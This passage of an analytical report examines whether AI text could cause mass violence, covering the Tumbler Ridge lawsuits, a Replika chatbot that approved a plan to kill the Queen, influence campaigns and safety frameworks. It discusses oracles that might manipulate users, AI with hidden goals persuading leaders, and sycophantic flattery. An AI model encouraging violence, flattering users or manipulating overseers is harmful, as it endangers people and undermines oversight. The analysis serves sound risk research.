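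There is less public evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the attack or helped plan it. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the survivors, says "the chatbot is helping plan murders". The magazine *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised something Van Rootselaar made and given her practical advice, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

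| Claim | Established | Alleged | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT encouraged the attack | She talked with ChatGPT about violence | It validated users in crisis and praised something she had made | The First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots |
| ChatGPT helped to plan the attack | Some of the conversations concern weapons | It gave her practical help | The same |
| OpenAI failed to warn anyone | It reviewed and closed her account but did not tell the police | Reviewers recommended a warning and leaders overruled them | The threat did not meet its threshold, and it had no legal duty to warn |

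By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It had first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for some of the later lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

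On 18 November, OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss all the cases. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. It also denied that it had any duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

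In American law, a motion to dismiss argues that a claim should fail even if the facts alleged are true, so a win for OpenAI on these grounds wouldn't show that ChatGPT's replies were harmless. Nor would a win for the plaintiffs on the failure to warn show that the replies made any difference to the attack. The trials over RTLM were similarly limited as evidence of what its broadcasts caused.

The conversations should soon provide better evidence. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting,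 according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote and in what order, including whether Van Rootselaar described a plan before she received any encouragement or advice, but not why she acted. Early reports said the motive was unclear and that she had a history of contact with the police over her mental health, according to Newswav's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

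### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

In an older British case, the chatbot's encouragement is already on record. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He surrendered without hurting anyone. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and received a nine-year sentence in October 2023.

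In the weeks before, Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika and regarded as a girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied admiringly. It also approved of his plan to kill the Queen.

The effect of these replies is much less clear. Chail wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. He had also applied to join the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police to get closer to the royal family. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic, but found that he had had homicidal thoughts before then. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but it probably did not give him the idea.

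The answer also depends on what the chatbot's replies are compared with. Chail might have done the same thing without a chatbot, but one that argued with him or urged him to get help might have stopped him. If both are true, the app's agreement caused no extra harm compared with having no chatbot, but considerable harm compared with having a better one. A lawsuit over a defective product is often about the comparison with a better chatbot, whereas the question of whether AI makes the world more violent is mostly about the comparison with no chatbot.

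In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Edelson says that Van Rootselaar was not simply typing a question into Google. If a search engine would have given her the same information, ChatGPT contributed little to her planning. It could still have encouraged her with praise, which a search engine doesn't give.

### What a warning could have changed

British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the RCMP, Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but OpenAI closed the shooter's account about eight months before the shooting. Officers would have had to find grounds to act and then keep her from getting a weapon until the following February, or persuade her to accept help that worked. They already knew about her mental health, so a call might have changed their view of the danger, or they might only have noted it in her file.

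OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary said the company would no longer require a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before contacting the police, and that it would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. These statements support the view that the old threshold was too high, but both came after the attack had revealed which of many disturbing accounts belonged to a killer.

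A Florida case shows how hard it can be to know whether a warning prevented violence. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. Because the police intervened, nobody could find out whether OpenAI's report saved the woman's life or whether he never intended to carry out the threat.

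OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without one, a rise could mean that more users are dangerous, that the company is looking harder, or that it has lowered its threshold for reporting. To judge the reports, we would also need to know how many led to an arrest, how many concerned people who posed no threat, and how many attackers the company missed.

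### How often violent conversations end in nothing

Most people who write to a chatbot about violence are not planning any. They may be upset by the news, writing a thriller or studying a war. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish these conversations from dangerous ones.

Identifying attackers among a chatbot's users is difficult because they are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will carry out a serious attack in the next year. An excellent filter might detect 90% of the attackers and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 45 attackers but also flag about 500,000 other people, so about one in 11,000 flagged users would be an attacker.

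Human reviewers can rule out many of the others, but they have limited time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. Reviewers also have a harder task than the filter, because the conversations that reach them already look alarming. A lower threshold for contacting the police would catch more future attackers, but would also send officers to many more people who had only written something disturbing.

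The public record makes conversations about violence look like a reliable sign of an attack, because they usually become public only when somebody has died or the police have made an arrest. The record of rumours is skewed in the same way. OpenAI could correct this by taking a random sample of flagged accounts and finding out how many of their owners later committed violence, though it would need the cooperation of the police and strong protection for users' privacy.

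Even that study would show only how well violent conversations predict attacks, not whether the chatbot's replies made attacks more likely. People who already intend violence may talk about it more, in which case their conversations would predict violence even if the replies had no effect. Better evidence might come from a sudden change in a chatbot's behaviour. For example, Rijo reports that OpenAI now withholds practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they show no sign of violent intent. Researchers could in principle compare users just above and below the age limit, though attacks are probably too rare for this to reveal an effect.

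### Unrest and fake pictures

A chatbot can influence a lone attacker in private, but a message usually has to be public to gather a crowd. The AI content linked to recent unrest has mostly been images and video. AI-generated images reportedly circulated during the French riots of October 2026, and a fake video reportedly preceded clashes in Ujjain, in central India, in September 2026.

These are boundary cases, because people may take a picture as proof of the words beside it. If people would have believed and acted on the caption without the picture, as some did with the false name after the Southport murders, then the words caused most of the post's effect.

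An image that first appears during a riot can't have started it, though it may have kept people angry or spread the riot to another town. A video that appears before a clash could have started it, but so could whatever led someone to make the video. To estimate the video's effect, an investigator would need to know who saw it, when, and whether people who hadn't seen it were as likely to join in.

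People can also easily overstate how much AI adds to the danger of a fake. India's kidnapping rumours spread with a real film whose ending someone had cut. If someone could have misled the same people with an old photograph and a false caption, an AI image generator saved some effort but added little to the danger. It would add more if no suitable real picture existed, or if it let someone make a new fake for every street and every hour of a riot.

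### Influence campaigns

AI companies publish threat reports about people who misuse their models, including governments and firms that run covert influence campaigns. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations against opponents in China and abroad. OpenAI judged from these reports that the effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

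That describes how much work the operators did, not how many people they influenced. Officials writing status reports for their superiors also have reason to exaggerate their success. The refusal shows that a safeguard can work in a particular conversation, but people backed by a large organisation can write the plan themselves or use another model.

When companies have measured the reach of influence campaigns, it has usually been modest. In its first report on such campaigns, in May 2024, OpenAI rated the spread of five of them on a six-point scale. None scored above 2, meaning there was no sign that real people were widely sharing their posts. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts for political clients. These accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

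An interaction may be only a like, so even tens of thousands of them are weak evidence that opinions changed. The service's operators also used Claude to decide when each account should comment, like or share. Claude still only wrote text, but the accounts acted on its decisions, so the whole system did more than return text to a reader.

The second International AI Safety Report concluded in early 2026 that people were using AI for manipulation but that this was not yet widespread. That seems to fit the public evidence, which probably leaves out the most successful campaigns. Companies catch careless operators more easily than careful ones, and they can't see what people do with openly available models on their own computers. Campaigns in private messaging groups may also have a large effect without any post going viral, as the kidnapping warnings in India did.

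Still, most of these campaigns had far less distribution than the *Daily Mail* gave the Zinoviev letter. AI makes it easier to write a thousand posts, but a fake account with no followers has few readers. The risk would be greater if an operator used AI to write for a popular newspaper, a trusted public figure or an existing network of real supporters.

### Whether AI text has caused mass violence

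AI text has not caused mass violence or a state crisis in any well-documented case. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best-documented candidate among the attacks with many victims, but one person carried it out, so it was not mass violence in the sense used here. Whether ChatGPT's replies contributed is also still unclear. The unrest in France and India is closer to the definition, but pictures played a large part in the AI content, and its effect on the crowds is unknown. The campaign against Japan's prime minister was an attempt to discredit a leader, which does not amount to a state crisis.

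The absence of a clear case is only mildly reassuring. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so we would probably have noticed if these conversations often turned peaceful people into killers. But ChatGPT was only released in late 2022, and massacres are rare. If AI text caused one massacre every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first four years would still be about 82%.

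Some harms would also be much easier to notice than others. When a chatbot user attacks a school, the police seize devices, journalists look for the conversations and families sue. If an official relied on a mistaken AI summary during a military crisis, the evidence might stay in a classified archive, as much of the evidence about the Tonkin intercepts did for decades.

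## Whether an AI that only outputs text is safe

The public record shows only that no AI text has clearly caused mass violence so far. The claim that an output-only system *cannot* cause a catastrophe is stronger, and it depends on an argument with three premises:

1. A catastrophe happens only if somebody or something acts in the world.
2. An output-only system cannot act. It can only return text to its readers.
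3. The readers will filter that text. At least one of the people whose help a catastrophe requires will recognise a dangerous answer and refuse to act on it.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows. The first is hard to dispute, but the second depends on what counts as acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the range of actions open to a system its "affordances". In their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has no affordances and so cannot affect the world, however intelligent he is. An AI that answers questions has some, because its operators read the answers. They also point out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. The main difference between that leader's emails and an AI's answers is that people obey the leader, so the argument depends mostly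 on how readers behave.

Officials who check the AI's output also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose they have a 99% chance of catching each AI error that could start a war, independently of the others. If 100 such errors reach them over the years, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Tools and oracles

Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called "tool AI". He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, for neglecting the idea. His critique was reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

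Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best achieve a goal. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool shows the user the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives. The user can change the settings or ignore the route. Google Maps isn't trying to maximise anything by getting people to follow its routes, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick them.

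He accepted that a tool could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. When others objected that people would build agents anyway to gain power, he replied that this called for security measures against those people. He claimed that a tool would be far safer than an agent, not that it couldn't cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky (2012), replying for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that people often can't check a tool's advice. For example, a chess computer's recommendation to move a pawn is based on a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have to take this on faith. Programming the tool to give clear explanations doesn't remove the problem, because it must then choose among explanations by predicting what each will lead the user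 to believe.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally leaves decisions to people. Cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because waiting for a human would be too slow. The same need for speed could remove human readers from military and financial systems, where false reports are especially dangerous.

Modern chatbots fit Karnofsky's description less well than Google Maps does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that human evaluators prefer. This rewards text for its effect on a reader, so a flattering answer may score better than an accurate one. Karnofsky's reason for not expecting trickery is therefore weaker for chatbots, even if they can only output text.

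The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "oracles," AIs that only answer questions, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thought an oracle could be a tool without goals or an agent that can act only through its answers. Asking a powerful AI for blueprints seemed safer to him than letting it build things. But he warned that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked as intended. He also thought it was not obvious which kind of AI is safest, partly because some kinds depend more on the judgment of a single person.

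Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the same point about misuse. It also suggests that an oracle might manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions, or might find that simplifying or controlling the world makes questions about it easier to answer.

### An AI without goals

The most developed version of the argument relies on a design meant to remove any such motive. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", in which one part generates theories to explain data and the other uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data, so it would never learn from the effects of its answers on people. It would also answer each question with no memory of earlier ones.

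The design separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A newspaper report that Iraq had bought uranium would enter the data as a claim by that newspaper, and the system would estimate separately whether Iraq had bought any. This could help with sources like Curveball, because a hundred reports based on his word would count as one man's claims, but only if the reports identified him as their source.

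Even a system with no goals can influence what it predicts. Suppose a government publishes the system's estimate of the probability that a neighbouring state will attack within a month. The neighbour's reaction to the estimate can change that probability. If the government publishes 10%, both sides may stay calm, and the actual probability may be 10%. If it publishes 70%, both may mobilise, and the actual probability may be 70%. Because both forecasts would be accurate, training for accuracy alone does not favour the peaceful one.

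Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer will have no effect, for example because someone will delete it at once. A second copy of the system could then judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. The assumption prevents the system from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, but anyone who reads the answer is relying on a probability calculated as if nobody would read it.

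In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a system that causes serious harm through hidden goals of its own. Such a system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible systems would do that, and nothing in the training would favour them.

A simplified calculation shows why coordination matters. If errors are independent and each has a 1 in 10 chance, a disaster that requires 20 of them has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, while a disaster that requires only one has a probability of 1 in 10. Very few mistaken texts were enough to bring about the Tonkin air strikes. The proof's reasoning gives little assurance against disasters that need only one or two ordinary mistakes.

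Bengio and colleagues say their result doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or people who deliberately use an honest system to do harm. They also propose a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much, for example by doubling them. The same system would calculate those odds, so if it mistranslated a message without detecting the error, it might also calculate that the translation was safe to release. The design is also incomplete because they specify what the step separating claims from facts must do but don't provide an algorithm for it.

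### Mistakes, misuse and a system's own goals

An AI without goals can't pursue ends of its own, but it can still be wrong or help someone who wants to do harm. Human authors caused the harm in all the historical cases, some by mistake and others deliberately, so those cases are much better evidence about errors and misuse than about an AI with its own aims.

A user can also supply the goals that the AI lacks. The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. If the user carries out each step, the AI outputs only text, but the two can still pursue a plan together.

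Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with its own goals would also depend on humans, for energy and hardware, until robots are common and dexterous. The AI might only need to influence the leaders of a government or company, who could then direct everyone below them. The researchers compare superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests.

The experiments don't support that comparison for current models, whose advantage over skilled debaters seems to come from how much they can say. More capable models might still find new ways to influence people. Bengio and colleagues also recognise that people who are hard to persuade are an important obstacle, because each attempt at persuasion risks revealing part of the plan. A system could reduce this risk by building trust first or by gently steering someone already choosing between two options.

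An AI that only outputs text could also mislead people without stating anything false. If it summarised reports for a minister, it could leave out the reassuring parts, either deliberately, as Bismarck did with the Ems dispatch, or by mistake.

### Who reads the text

If a defence ministry lets ten vetted analysts use an AI that only outputs text, and keeps its answers secret, those answers can't set off a riot or a lynching, because the crowd never sees them. This protection lasts only while the answers stay secret, and secret texts can leak, as the Zinoviev letter did.

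Limiting who can read the AI's output does much less to keep decision-makers from being deceived. Like the officials who handled the Tonkin intercepts, the analysts inform people who can order an attack. Vetting shows whether analysts are loyal and discreet, but not whether they will notice a mistranslation. Secrecy can even make mistakes harder to catch by keeping out people who would notice them, as it did with the Niger papers.

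Who reads the answers therefore matters more than how many people read them. Ten mathematicians using the system to look for proofs are unlikely to start a war by misreading its answers. If the readers advise a president, the ministry could require them to consult the original message and get a second, independent translation.

A public chatbot has many more readers, and nearly all of them would reject a call to violence. Each gets an answer in private, so a chatbot is a poor way to gather a crowd. Most readers' caution also helps because people who would riot only in a group won't have one to join if everyone else stays home. But that caution doesn't protect against a lone attacker, such as the man who brought a crossbow to Windsor Castle, or against a minister who consults the chatbot during a crisis.

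A chatbot can also make the same mistake in millions of private conversations. After a murder, people who had seen a false name for the suspect on social media might ask a chatbot whether the name was right. If the chatbot had taken the name from the same posts, its answer would look like independent confirmation. The company could correct this error in one place, which nobody could do with the rumours of 1923, but it would need to notice the error before a crowd formed.

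Human readers are least effective as a filter when users post an AI's text elsewhere. The first reader may be the person who asked for propaganda, and he has no reason to stop it. He can also ask for twenty versions and post the most inflammatory, which makes the published text more dangerous than the average answer. Later readers don't see his request or any warning the AI attached, and they may not know that an AI wrote the text. They may trust it because a relative forwarded it. The text could also affect people who never read it, as broadcasts by the Rwandan radio station RTLM seem to have affected people in villages its signal didn't reach.

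Preventing an AI from sending messages provides little protection when its user can copy the text and send it in a few seconds. Developers can still refuse some requests, and platforms can slow the spread of a post.

### What AI makes easier

To judge how much danger AI adds, we need to know what limited earlier propagandists, forgers and recruiters. The table compares eight ways AI could increase the harm that text does.

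| Mechanism | What limited it in the past | Does AI ease the limit? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Writers' time and wages | Yes, greatly | Strong that text is cheaper; weak that more text means more harm |
| Forgery | Knowledge of the supposed author, and access to a believable channel | Partly; it helps with wording but not access | Weak; no well-documented state crisis has come from an AI forgery |
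| Tailoring | Knowledge of each reader | Yes | Fairly strong that it adds little to persuasion in short conversations |
| Speed | Hours or days to write, translate or reply | Yes | Strong for writing; little direct evidence from crises |
| Sustained dialogue | A recruiter could talk to only a few people at once | Yes | Strong for opinions and petitions; only individual cases for violence |
| Distribution | Control of a newspaper, transmitter or large audience | Little for an unknown account, but popular chatbots already have an audience | Moderate; most exposed campaigns reached few people |
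| Authority | An official position, a reputation or a personal relationship | Sometimes, if readers trust the AI or an official repeats its answer | Weak |
| Organised followers | Leaders, weapons and people willing to use them | No | Strong that they mattered in the past; no documented case of AI supplying them |

AI helps most with producing text. Bales suggests that a propagandist could combine AI-written text with the recommender systems that choose what people see online. The AI would not need to write a different message for each person, because the recommender could show each message to the people most likely to respond to it. The experiments that found weak results for personalised arguments didn't test this, because the researchers chose who would read each message.

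Sustained dialogue may be the most important change. Human recruiters like those in Rwanda can talk to only a few people in a day, while an AI could hold thousands of conversations at once. But an AI couldn't stand at a man's door with armed companions, and nobody has measured how much of a recruiter's success comes from conversation rather than the threat of violence.

### Attention, trust and willing perpetrators

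Sceptics can argue that AI mostly supplies what propagandists already had. Almost anyone could have invented the rumours in Tokyo and India, which drew their power from the people who repeated them.

In a simple model, the number of people who act on a message is the number who read it, multiplied by the share of readers who believe it and the share of believers who are willing to act. If a million people read a post, 5% believe it, and one believer in 5,000 is willing to attack someone, there will be ten attackers. A propagandist who uses AI to write a thousand more versions of the post gains nothing unless at least one of those three numbers rises.

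Extra text may not attract more readers. If people still read 20 messages a day when the number of messages grows tenfold, the average message is a tenth as likely to be read. As easily made fakes become common, readers may also come to doubt everything they see, as Glaeser's model predicts. That would protect people from false alarms but also make them slower to believe true ones.

Willing perpetrators are even harder to produce. If Anderson is right that states always carry out large-scale mass murder within a country, more persuasive text can't replace an army. Bales, who takes the risks of AI seriously, accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Persuading people to vote differently is much easier than persuading them to kill.

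This is a strong argument against the idea that floods of AI propaganda will turn a peaceful country violent, but it is much weaker where attention, trust and armed followers are already in place. A president's advisers already have his attention and often his trust, and he commands an army. Someone who relied on an AI summary to brief him would not need to persuade the public.

Companies that run popular chatbots also have an audience that anonymous accounts lack. According to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Most of them use AI for ordinary tasks and may not trust it about politics. Still, if a propagandist controlled such a chatbot, or its company missed a serious error, its output would have more potential readers than any newspaper in the historical cases had.

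### Using AI to check claims

AI can also strengthen the filter by checking documents before people act on them. One of the Niger papers gave the wrong weekday for a meeting, which a computer can check instantly. Before the Tonkin air strikes, a system that compared the NSA's translation with the navy's could have flagged the difference in time for someone to ask about it.

But analysts can use such a system only if they have the evidence and want to know the answer. No software could have shown Indonesian villagers the autopsy reports that the army kept secret, and a faster fact-check would probably not have stopped the boycott of Qatar.

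The checker also needs to be independent of the writer. If an analyst asks one model to translate a message and then check the translation, it may well repeat any mistake it made. Using two models from different companies would be better, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

One AI can persuade another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive to other models than earlier ones were. Training models to resist persuasion reduced their changes of opinion by up to 62% without harming their general abilities. That is promising, but 62% was the best result, and a large part of the effect remained. Because the tests used conversations between models, the results apply more to AI systems that screen messages than to human readers.

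Research on conspiracy theories provides better evidence about people, because talking with an AI reduced participants' false beliefs. But in a crisis, the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one. Someone who has just heard that attackers are coming may look for a weapon before checking whether the report is true.

### How companies and the EU treat manipulation

Developers disagree about whether manipulation is among the most severe risks of AI. OpenAI once tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. In April 2025, it announced that it would instead handle persuasion by setting rules for how its models behave, restricting their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse.

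One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was "a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the change, saying that manipulation is hard to test before a model's release and is a less clearly defined risk than help with a biological or chemical weapon.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies a year later in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has set three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". OpenAI (2026) also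 says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September as a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1, dated April 2026, keeps the category. The framework's contents list places it under misuse, separately from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

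In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) also called its threshold exploratory, but described a way to test how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI tries to steer them. They explicitly tell the model to steer people in only one of these two groups. They then measure attitudes again and observe what participants do.

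The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Its definition covers attempts to influence either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it includes deception that needs to reach only a few readers.

| | Status of manipulation | What the definition emphasises | Approach |
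|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Systemic risk without danger tiers; outside the Preparedness Framework since April 2025 | Influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate opinion | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory critical capability level, under misuse | Large changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Tests with human participants |
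| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk that signatories must assess | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Risk assessment by the company |

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better way to address manipulation than testing it beforehand. One good reason to agree is that the danger of a text depends heavily on who reads it and when, and researchers testing a model can't recreate a town on the verge of a riot. Monitoring can also reveal an influence campaign that produces thousands of similar posts.

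However, a company can monitor only its own service. People can run open-source models on their own computers, where the company that developed the model can't see what it writes. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, in which open-source models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025, though OpenRouter's customers aren't typical users. Monitoring may also be too slow for a crisis in which an official acts within the hour. Tests before release are therefore still useful, even if they measure only how well a model persuades individuals.

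OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. "Materially contributing" is a sensible standard because it doesn't require proof that nobody would have died without the model. The death threshold is less well suited to violence between groups. The Kishinev pogrom killed 49 people, and the kidnapping rumours in India led to at least two dozen deaths spread over many incidents. The definition doesn't exclude smaller incidents, but a company that looked mainly for single large ones could miss a series of lynchings.

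The definitions also leave out harm caused by mistakes. OpenAI and the EU both describe manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of behaviour, and Google DeepMind describes it as misuse, so all three imply that someone intends to influence people. If an AI mistranslated an intercepted message and an analyst passed the translation on, neither would have that intent. Companies might deal with the error under their policies on accuracy or military use, but their rules on manipulation would not require them to look for it.
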